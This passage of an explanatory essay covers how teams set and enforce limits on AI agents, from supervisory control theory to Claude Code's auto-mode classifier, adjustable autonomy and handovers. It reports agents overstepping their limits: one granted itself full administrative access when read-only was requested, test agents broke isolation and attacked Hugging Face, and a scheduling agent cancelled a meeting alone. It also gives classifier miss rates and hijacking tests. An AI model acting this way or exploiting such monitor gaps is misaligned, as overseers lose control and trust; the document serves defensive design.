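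A limit based on which code uses a function is enforceable because a program can check it. Checking a limit such as "low-risk changes" would require someone's judgement. The program may still miss some uses of the function, for example if a shop's own software calls it over the internet.

The entries also depend on each other. Ten changes a day is a sensible limit if a careful review takes half an hour, because the engineer then spends five hours a day on reviews. If she goes on holiday, her silence counts as a rejection of every change. This is safe but stops all repairs, so the team should name a deputy.

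### Ramadge and Wonham's test

A clearly written limit may still be impossible to enforce. Engineers can test for this in discrete-event systems, which change through separate events such as "tests pass" or "release" rather than continuously. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down, which it cannot. The supervisor is usually a program that tracks the events so far and selects which ones to block next, but it cannot make an event happen.

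A limit is then a set of permitted sequences of events. A supervisor can enforce it exactly when, after any permitted sequence, no uncontrollable event can break it. In symbols:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here *L* contains every sequence that can happen, *K̄* contains the permitted sequences and all their beginnings, and *Σᵤ* contains the uncontrollable events. The left side takes each permitted beginning, adds one uncontrollable event, and keeps the results that can happen. The limit passes if all these results are still permitted.

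Suppose a team's limit is "no untested code reaches customers", and there are three events: edit, tests pass and release. The limit is enforceable if the release tool needs a token from the supervisor, because the supervisor can withhold the token after every edit until the tests pass.

Now suppose the tool releases the latest code every hour on a timer. The supervisor can't block a release that follows a permitted edit, so the sequence "edit, release" can happen although the limit forbids it. The limit therefore fails the enforceability test. This is true even if the software tests nearly always finish within the hour, because a limit fails if any violation is possible, however rare.

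The team could instead look for a stricter limit that passes. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every limit contains a unique largest part that a supervisor can enforce, though this part may permit nothing. To find it, a program removes every sequence that an uncontrollable event could carry outside the limit. Removing some sequences can make others fail the same check, so the program repeats it until nothing changes. In *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, a 2026 paper, a robot must avoid a dangerous state but can slip into it from a neighbouring one. A supervisor cannot prevent the slip, so it has to keep the robot out of the neighbouring state as well.

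For the release timer, the same reasoning would forbid all edits, because any edit might go live before the tests finish. The team can avoid this by having the agent edit a draft folder while the timer releases only from another folder. The supervisor then blocks copying between the two until the tests pass.

Ramadge and Wonham look for the least restrictive supervisor that enforces the limit and still lets the system finish its work, because a supervisor that blocked everything it could would satisfy many limits but be useless. In their example, a cat and a mouse live in five rooms, and the supervisor can shut all but one of the doors. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. The supervisor waits until one of them leaves its starting room and then shuts the other in. The cat may roam the remaining rooms, but the mouse may enter only those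 from which it can return.

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) describes supervisors that can block events and also force certain events to happen ahead of uncontrollable ones. The original limit would be enforceable if the invented release tool obeyed a "hold" command that always arrived before the timer ran out, but not if the command sometimes got lost on the network.

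The supervisor must also receive enough information. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor that sees only some events can enforce a limit exactly only if the limit is observable as well as controllable. Suppose the example team's supervisor receives test results but no notice of edits. A release is allowed after "edit, tests pass" and forbidden after "edit, tests pass, edit", but the supervisor cannot tell these sequences apart, so it must either allow both releases or refuse both. The team can fix this by making each token valid only for the exact version that passed the tests.

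Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, add that when a supervisor observes only some events, there may be no single least restrictive solution. They also note that ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million combined states. A team would therefore probably apply the test to a small part of its system, such as the path from edit to release.

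A limit can pass the test and still be inadequate. The yen repair complied with "no untested code reaches customers" because its code had passed the tests. The test also covers only the events in the team's description. If the coding agent can write directly to a live server, withholding a token from the release tool won't stop it.

### What an international standard means by "controllable"

Standards bodies use "controllable" more loosely. Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a controllable AI system must be able to show its state to a controller, who may be a person or another external agent. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

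The release tool with the timer could meet both conditions by displaying the version it is about to release and obeying a command to restore the old one. Untested code would still reach customers before the tool restored the old version. The two conditions help a team check that a system has working controls, while Ramadge and Wonham's test shows whether those controls are enough to enforce a particular limit.

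The ISO/IEC definitions also help in writing the fallback entry. They count an uncertain state as unsafe, and they define a system as out of control if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out instructions, for instance because communication has failed. If the invented team loses contact with its coding agent, it should therefore withdraw the agent's access from the server side, even though the agent may be working normally. A fallback that depends on the agent receiving a message would not work while contact is lost.

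### Instruction, permission, isolation or a checking model

A team can tell an agent about a limit, deny it the permission it would need to cross the limit, isolate it from whatever it might damage, or have a separate model check its actions. An instruction influences the agent but cannot stop it from crossing the limit. Suppose the invented team tells its coding agent not to write to the currency table. If the agent runs 20,000 commands a month and breaks the instruction once in every 1,000, it will do so 20 times a month. A checking model that misses 17 per cent of these breaches would let three or four through. If the agent's account cannot write to the table, none of the 20 attempts will succeed through that account. The instruction is still worth giving, because an agent that has been told the limit can hand the job over sooner.

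Permissions are exact, but they don't depend on why an agent acts. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Permissions alone might not have prevented this, because an account that can grant one role may also be able to grant the other. Anthropic reports that its checking model detected the mismatch with the request and stopped the agent.

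Isolation prevents an agent from causing dangerous events, so no supervisor has to block them. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face.

A checking model can compare an action with what the user wanted, but it will sometimes be wrong, so it is best used for limits that nobody can write as an exact rule. In the specification for the invented coding agent, permissions can restrict the agent to its folder, isolation can restrict it to the test server, and a counter can limit it to ten changes a day. Only the entry for the agent's function, "repair faults in receipts", needs interpretation.

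Anthropic uses several of these methods together. According to its configuration guide, rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first apply before anything reaches the checking model. In March 2026, the company still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment as well, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

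Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with automatic checks. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Actions on a list.** Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without a check, because users can review and undo them later.
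3. **Everything else.** The checking model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, examines shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes to files outside the project.

Suspending the broad rules matters because they are common. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command.

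Auto mode would probably not have stopped the yen repair. The shared currency function was in the project folder, so the edit would have fallen into the second tier and gone ahead without a check. The invented team would have needed its own rule requiring the agent to ask before changing that file.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without written reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. The second reconsiders only what the first has blocked, and reasons before it answers. It can therefore overturn a mistaken refusal but cannot catch anything that the first stage missed. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

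| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are overeager. The classifier's first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one of the ten overeager ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two overeager ones. The second stage therefore avoids about 800 needless refusals for each additional overeager action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the action deletes a draft, but not if it deletes the customer database.

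The 17 per cent is also uncertain. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 9 to 29 per cent. But they came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could have left out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action.

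After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to the user. If no user is present, the system ends the process. In the invented specification's terms, the refusals are a handover trigger and the ended process is a fallback state.

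The limit on retries matters because every attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to classify similar attempts the same way.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. Administrators can also disable auto mode for everyone, so the user does not fully control who may change the limit.

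Outside tests of auto mode are encouraging but limited. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's newest models in auto mode through text the models read, and no attempt succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Neither test measured overeager actions, and Anthropic's August account gives no new figure to replace the 17 per cent.

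Auto mode began in March 2026 as a preview for Team customers. On 14 August, after the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, later versions start in auto mode on any plan when someone uses the agent interactively in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the three plans. Many people will therefore be subject to the classifier's limits without having chosen them.

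### Limits that change with conditions

A fixed limit of 20 refunds an hour may be too low during a sale and too high at four in the morning. Manheim proposed dynamic safety envelopes for such cases in 2018. An envelope is a set of limits within which an automatic system may act freely. In a dynamic envelope, people revise those limits when software detects a change in conditions.

Manheim's example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from new ones. If a statistical test shows that the accounts' behavior has changed, the program stops or excludes the new data from its training until someone reviews the change. The envelope might also list types of account that the program may not ban without review.

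In the invented team, the payment system could allow up to twice the usual number of refunds for each hour of the week. If agents usually issue 12 refunds in a given hour, the system would hold the 25th and alert the manager, who could raise the limit if there was a good reason. She should also approve any change to the usual number, so that the limit doesn't rise unnoticed as refunds increase.

An envelope detects only changes in what it measures. If yen payments averaged 5,000 yen before the yen repair, they would have dropped to 50 afterwards. An envelope around the average payment in each currency would have detected the drop almost immediately. An envelope around total income might have missed it, because if yen payments made up a thousandth of the total, income would have fallen by only about 0.1 per cent.

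Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and considered the idea a stopgap that might make systems only marginally safer. One advantage is that someone other than the people who run the system, such as a regulator or an industry group, could set the envelope.

### Why limits on each agent may not limit the whole

Suppose the invented team runs five support agents, each of which may refund up to $2,000 a day. Together they can refund $10,000 a day. If the team adds five more agents, the total rises to $20,000, although nobody has changed a limit. Subagents can have the same effect. If an agent with a limit of 100 commands starts ten subagents with the same limit, together they can run 1,100 commands.

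A shared budget prevents this. The payment system could allow all the agents together $5,000 of refunds a day, however many there are. It would have to check the balance and deduct each refund in a single step, or two agents could both spend the same last $100. One faulty agent could use up the whole budget early in the day, so each agent should also have its own limit.

If subagents share a budget, the system has to record whose request they are working on. According to Zheng and colleagues, ExxonMobil's system for repairing drilling data passes the user's identity from the supervising agent to each tool. It also limits how often the agents can repeat a loop and keeps records that nobody can alter. With the same information, the team in the invented example could count every subagent's commands against the budget for the engineer's original request.

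Other joint effects are harder to count because they don't come from adding similar actions. If one agent may cut a price by 20 per cent and another may give a customer 20 per cent off, the customer can get a total discount of 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) while both agents stay within their limits. *Incremental Autonomy* (Rovatsos, 2022) describes a care home that connects a room monitor to a voice assistant. The assistant misunderstands a resident and a device in the room malfunctions. The resident tries to correct the problem, and the monitor wrongly registers this as an emergency.

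Rovatsos therefore expects AI components to need explicit integrity constraints, which are conditions that must remain true whatever the components do. The invented team could require that no customer pay less than 75 per cent of the listed price without a person's approval. The best place to enforce this is just before the payment, because that is the last event the team can block. A check there would have caught both the combined discount and the undercharging in yen.

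Limits on the whole system can also conflict with each other. Suppose the invented company's security department doesn't let finance approve a change until security has, and the finance department doesn't let security approve it until finance has. Either rule would work alone, but together they stop every release. Ramadge and Wonham show that simple prohibitions remain enforceable when combined, but that two supervisors that each let work finish may together prevent it from finishing. Wonham and colleagues call such separate supervisors "myopic" and note that the computation needed to rule out conflicts can grow exponentially. With only a few rules, the team could find this conflict by tracing one release on paper. Fixing it would require someone with the authority to change both departments' rules, which the head of payments may not have.

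## When should autonomy be raised, lowered or handed back?

The invented team's specification names the head of payments as the person who may change the coding agent's limits, but it doesn't cover when to change them. The smallest such decision is whether the agent takes a single action alone or asks someone first.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treats asking as a choice between expected values. His example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. Each choice has one value if she wants the appointment and another if she doesn't. With invented values from 0 to 1, they might be:

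| LookOut's choice | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fill it in | 1 | 0 |

If the chance that she wants it is *p*, asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) on average, and the other two rows are averaged the same way. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 25 per cent, and filling in the appointment is best when it is above 75 per cent. In between, LookOut should ask. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

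LookOut's user knows whether she wants a meeting, so her answer is nearly always right. An engineer who has to approve a command may not know what it will do. A rule for agents therefore also needs the chance that the reviewer catches an error. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a harmful error, *L* the loss it would cause, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Asking is cheaper when:

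p · L · d > c

Suppose an action has a 0.002 probability (*p*) of causing a €50,000 loss (*L*), and asking a person to approve it costs €5 (*c*). The expected loss is then €100 per action. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, asking prevents about €17 of expected loss. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5 per cent, so asking prevents about €5, about as much as it costs.

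Even the better reviewer leaves €83 of the expected loss in place. An automatic comparison of charges that caught 80 per cent of the errors would be worth €80 per action, so the team might do better to build one than to ask more questions.

Wrong refusals and reviewer fatigue can also add to the cost of each question. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good actions, and each refusal causes €100 of delay, every question costs about €3 more. If one extra question tires her enough to lower her detection rate by a tenth of a percentage point for the next 100 questions, it costs another 100 × €100 × 0.001 = €10.

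### Where the asking rule breaks down

The rule relies on average losses, so it is a poor guide when a company could not survive the loss. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the payment records and every copy of them, at a cost of €5 million. The expected loss per command is €5. If reviewers catch 17 per cent of destructive commands, asking them about a command is worth 85 cents, so under the rule the agent goes ahead without asking. But the chance of losing the records within a year is about 31 per cent, and asking about all 365,000 commands would lower it only to about 26 per cent. The team should instead remove the agent's access to the copies.

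The team will also rarely know *p*, but it can use the other figures to calculate how high *p* must be for asking to pay. If an error loses €50,000 and a question costs €5, asking pays when more than 1 in 1,700 actions are errors, assuming the reviewer catches 17 per cent of them. If she catches only 5 per cent, the threshold is 1 in 500. The team then needs to know only whether the agent's error rate is above or below the threshold.

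An agent that decides when to ask has to estimate its own chance of error. If the true chance is 1 in 500 and the agent puts it at 1 in 10,000, it will value a question worth €17 at only 85 cents and go ahead without asking. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes that autonomous systems assess their competence through several separate factors. This could help, but a self-assessment may contain the same mistake as the work it assesses, as it probably would have in the yen repair.

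The team can check the agent's risk estimates against results. If the agent gives each of 1,000 actions a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about one should be wrong. If ten are wrong, the agent underestimates its risk tenfold. The sample has to include actions the agent took without asking for approval, because overconfidence causes harm when the agent doesn't ask.

### What if nobody answers?

An agent with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides alone by passing decisions to people or taking them back as it works. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a trial in its authors' research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

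The first version of the Friday agent learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. One user's agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user had not replied in time. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

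The researchers replaced this version with one that plans a whole sequence of steps, such as asking the user, delaying the meeting to gain time, asking again and finally deciding alone. To compare sequences, their model takes the likely quality of each party's decision, subtracts the cost of waiting for it, and weights the result by the chance of an answer at each moment. For a user in her office before a small meeting, it gave these values:

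| Sequence | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | −277 |
| Ask, then decide alone | 41.9 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide alone | 42.05 |

When the user had a passive role in a large meeting and was away from the department, asking the user first was no better than letting the agent decide alone.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. Users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. The trial had no comparison group, and a needless delay to a meeting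 does little harm.

Friday usually ended its sequence by deciding alone, because a late decision about a meeting can be worse than a mediocre one. A change to payment code can usually wait, so the invented team's agent could ask the engineer, hold the change, ask her deputy, and leave the change unreleased if neither answers. If wrong charges are already reaching customers, waiting can do more harm, and the last step might be to pause the affected payments.

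### Systems that learn when to ask

The designers of Friday had to supply most of the costs and probabilities. A competence-aware system learns some of them from how people respond. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe one with four levels. A person does the task, approves each action beforehand, watches and can override, or is not involved at all. The system works like this:

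1. Designers list which levels it may use for each action in each situation. A delivery robot might cross open ground alone but need approval at every door.
2. The system predicts how a person would respond at each level.
3. It plans the cheapest way to reach its goal, counting the person's effort as a cost.
4. It records each approval, refusal, override or lack of response, and updates its predictions.
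5. If it has reason to try a neighbouring level that it may not yet use, it must first get a person's permission. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration".

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give costs for a simulated car. Approving an action costs the person 2 units and watching it costs 1. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. If *q* is the chance that the person objects, approval costs 2 + 3*q* and watching costs 1 + 10*q*. Watching is therefore cheaper as long as *q* is below one in seven. (This simple comparison leaves out what the car does after a refusal.)

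In the 2020 simulations, a robot that repeated one delivery asked for approval of 45.8 per cent of its actions on the first run. By the 150th run, after about 275 responses, it did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. With random deliveries, it needed about 375 responses and 450 runs to learn to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere on the campus.

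The people in the later simulations were also programs. A car whose supervisor was 80 per cent consistent needed roughly twice as many responses as one whose supervisor was 90 or 100 per cent consistent. When some supervisors reacted to things the car's model left out, such as rain at night, the car could not tell when they would object and handed over control more often than necessary. A version that could add missing features to its model chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it met.

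Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the person responds, and acknowledge that the system is only as competent as that person believes it is. This is a serious weakness where reviewers miss most errors. If an engineer approved everything, the coding agent would learn to act without her approval. The invented team would also have to train such a system on results, such as the bank's record of what customers paid.

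Their proof that the system eventually finds the best level of autonomy assumes that the person responds consistently and settles into a stable pattern, and that relevant situations keep recurring. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the method to several operators whose behaviour may shift. That would suit a team whose night staff are more cautious than its day staff.

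### How long does a handover take?

An agent that lowers its autonomy halfway through a job has to pass the job to someone who may have been doing something else. Most measurements of how long this takes come from driving. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

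Drivers can take the wheel before they have full control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from automation. At 108 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, drivers normally have at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. Most people can take the wheel in that time, but they may not yet be able to drive well.

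If a car signals its driver to take over one second before a collision, most drivers cannot prevent it, but the car's log will show that a person was in charge at the moment of impact. A late request therefore makes the driver a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had too little time to control.

The same can happen with software. Suppose the coding agent gives the engineer a half-finished repair three minutes before an automatic release, and she needs 20 minutes to find out what it has changed. She is officially in charge when the release goes out but cannot yet judge whether to stop it. The team could avoid this by holding the release until she confirms she has taken over. The agent should also give her a list of changed files, unfinished steps and assumptions it has not checked.

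The team can work out how much time to allow by running drills and measuring how long people take to predict correctly what the next release will charge. It should allow enough time for the slowest people it expects to rely on, because a limit based on the average would be too short for many people.

Control can also pass from a person to an agent. Mirsky describes agents that take over for a limited time when they can do better than the person, as a guide dog does when it pulls its owner away from an obstacle. When an agent takes over, the person needs to know immediately that she has lost control and how to get it back.

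### What evidence justifies more autonomy?

Suppose the coding agent completes 300 repairs without a harmful error. If its true error rate is *p* and the repairs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the team can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. When there are no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

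If each error costs €50,000, an error rate of 1 per cent is still high, because the expected loss is €500 per repair. The early-session reviewer is worth her €5 until errors become rarer than 1 in 1,700. To show that they are that rare, the team would need about 5,100 repairs without an error, which would take 510 working days at ten repairs a day.

The 300 repairs also have to resemble the agent's future work. If only three of them involved yen, those three are compatible with an error rate of up to 63 per cent on yen repairs. The team's checks must also detect errors. If they find only 39 per cent, the share of silent faults that people fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

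The team must count every trial. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the team restarts the count after each failure, the agent will eventually complete 300 in a row.

A new model, tool or neighbouring agent can invalidate the record of 300 repairs, because those repairs tested a different system. The learning method has the same limit, since Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to settle only while the system's underlying capabilities stay fixed. Starting from nothing after every small update would be wasteful, so the team could have the new version repeat the old repairs overnight and keep it at a lower level of autonomy until it has also done some new ones. The repeated repairs would show whether it had become worse at familiar work, but not how it handles a new tool.

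### Widening step by step or setting a ceiling

Rovatsos argues that developers should increase autonomy incrementally and rigorously check that users can still control the system. That check requires evidence about people as well as the agent. Before the invented team lets its agent release receipt changes on its own, the manager should show in a drill that she can stop a bad change in time. An agent's perfect record is no evidence that she can, because nobody has had to stop it.

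Zheng and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil could raise or lower the autonomy of its system for repairing drilling data. The system could start by only recommending repairs, then carry them out under supervision once the company had more confidence in it and better ways to reverse mistakes. If conditions changed, the company could return it to only recommending repairs. They also suggest giving the system that advises oil field engineers more autonomy on individual tasks that software can verify and people can undo. They don't report having made any of these changes.

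Gradually widening an agent's autonomy works best for frequent, reversible actions whose results someone can check, because evidence accumulates quickly and mistakes can be undone. It works badly where the risk is a rare disaster. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent destroys records less than once in a million commands, the team would need about three million commands without one such loss. A fixed limit, such as no access to copies of the records, doesn't depend on that evidence.

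A ceiling on autonomy can also keep people doing work that software would do better. Basich and colleagues point out that a system with very strict initial limits may never reach its best level of autonomy. They recommend strict limits where failure would do serious harm and looser ones where it would do little. The invented team could let its agent release receipt changes on its own once its record is good enough, but still require a person's approval for any change to charges, whatever the agent's record.

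The team should also decide in advance what will lower the agent's autonomy. It makes sense to require hundreds of successes for an increase but only one serious error for a decrease, because an unnecessary decrease wastes some of the team's time, while an unjustified increase could cost it €50,000 per error.

### How to withdraw autonomy without stopping the service

A company can withdraw an agent's autonomy without delaying work only if something else can do that work. Suppose the team's agents handle 600 refunds a day and its staff can handle 150. If the manager switches the agents off, 450 customers a day will wait. If the fault affects large refunds, and a fifth of refunds exceed €100, she can send those 120 to staff and let the agents continue with the small ones under a tight daily limit. But if the agents may be sending money to the wrong people, she has to stop them all and let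 customers wait.

Returning an agent to an advisory role, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, is another partial withdrawal. It keeps the agent's analysis, but every action needs a person again. If handling a refund from scratch takes three minutes and checking an agent's recommendation takes one, staff who could process 150 refunds a day from scratch can process 450 with the agent's help. Hurried checks may miss the fault that led to the withdrawal, so the team should have staff look for that fault first.

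When withdrawing an agent's access, the manager should first block new jobs, then deal with the ones in progress. An agent that has sent a refund but not recorded it needs to finish or reverse the transaction before it loses access. Otherwise, a member of staff may refund the customer again. If nobody can trust the agent to finish, the payment system should list the agent's incomplete transactions for staff to settle by hand.

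These arrangements have to exist before anyone needs them. Staff need working accounts, written instructions and recent practice, and ordinary software must be able to take over any task that cannot wait for a person. The team could test this by working without its agents for one afternoon a month and counting the refunds it completes. If the number falls from 150 to 90 over a year, the manager has to restore the lost capacity or limit the agents to work that the remaining staff could take back.
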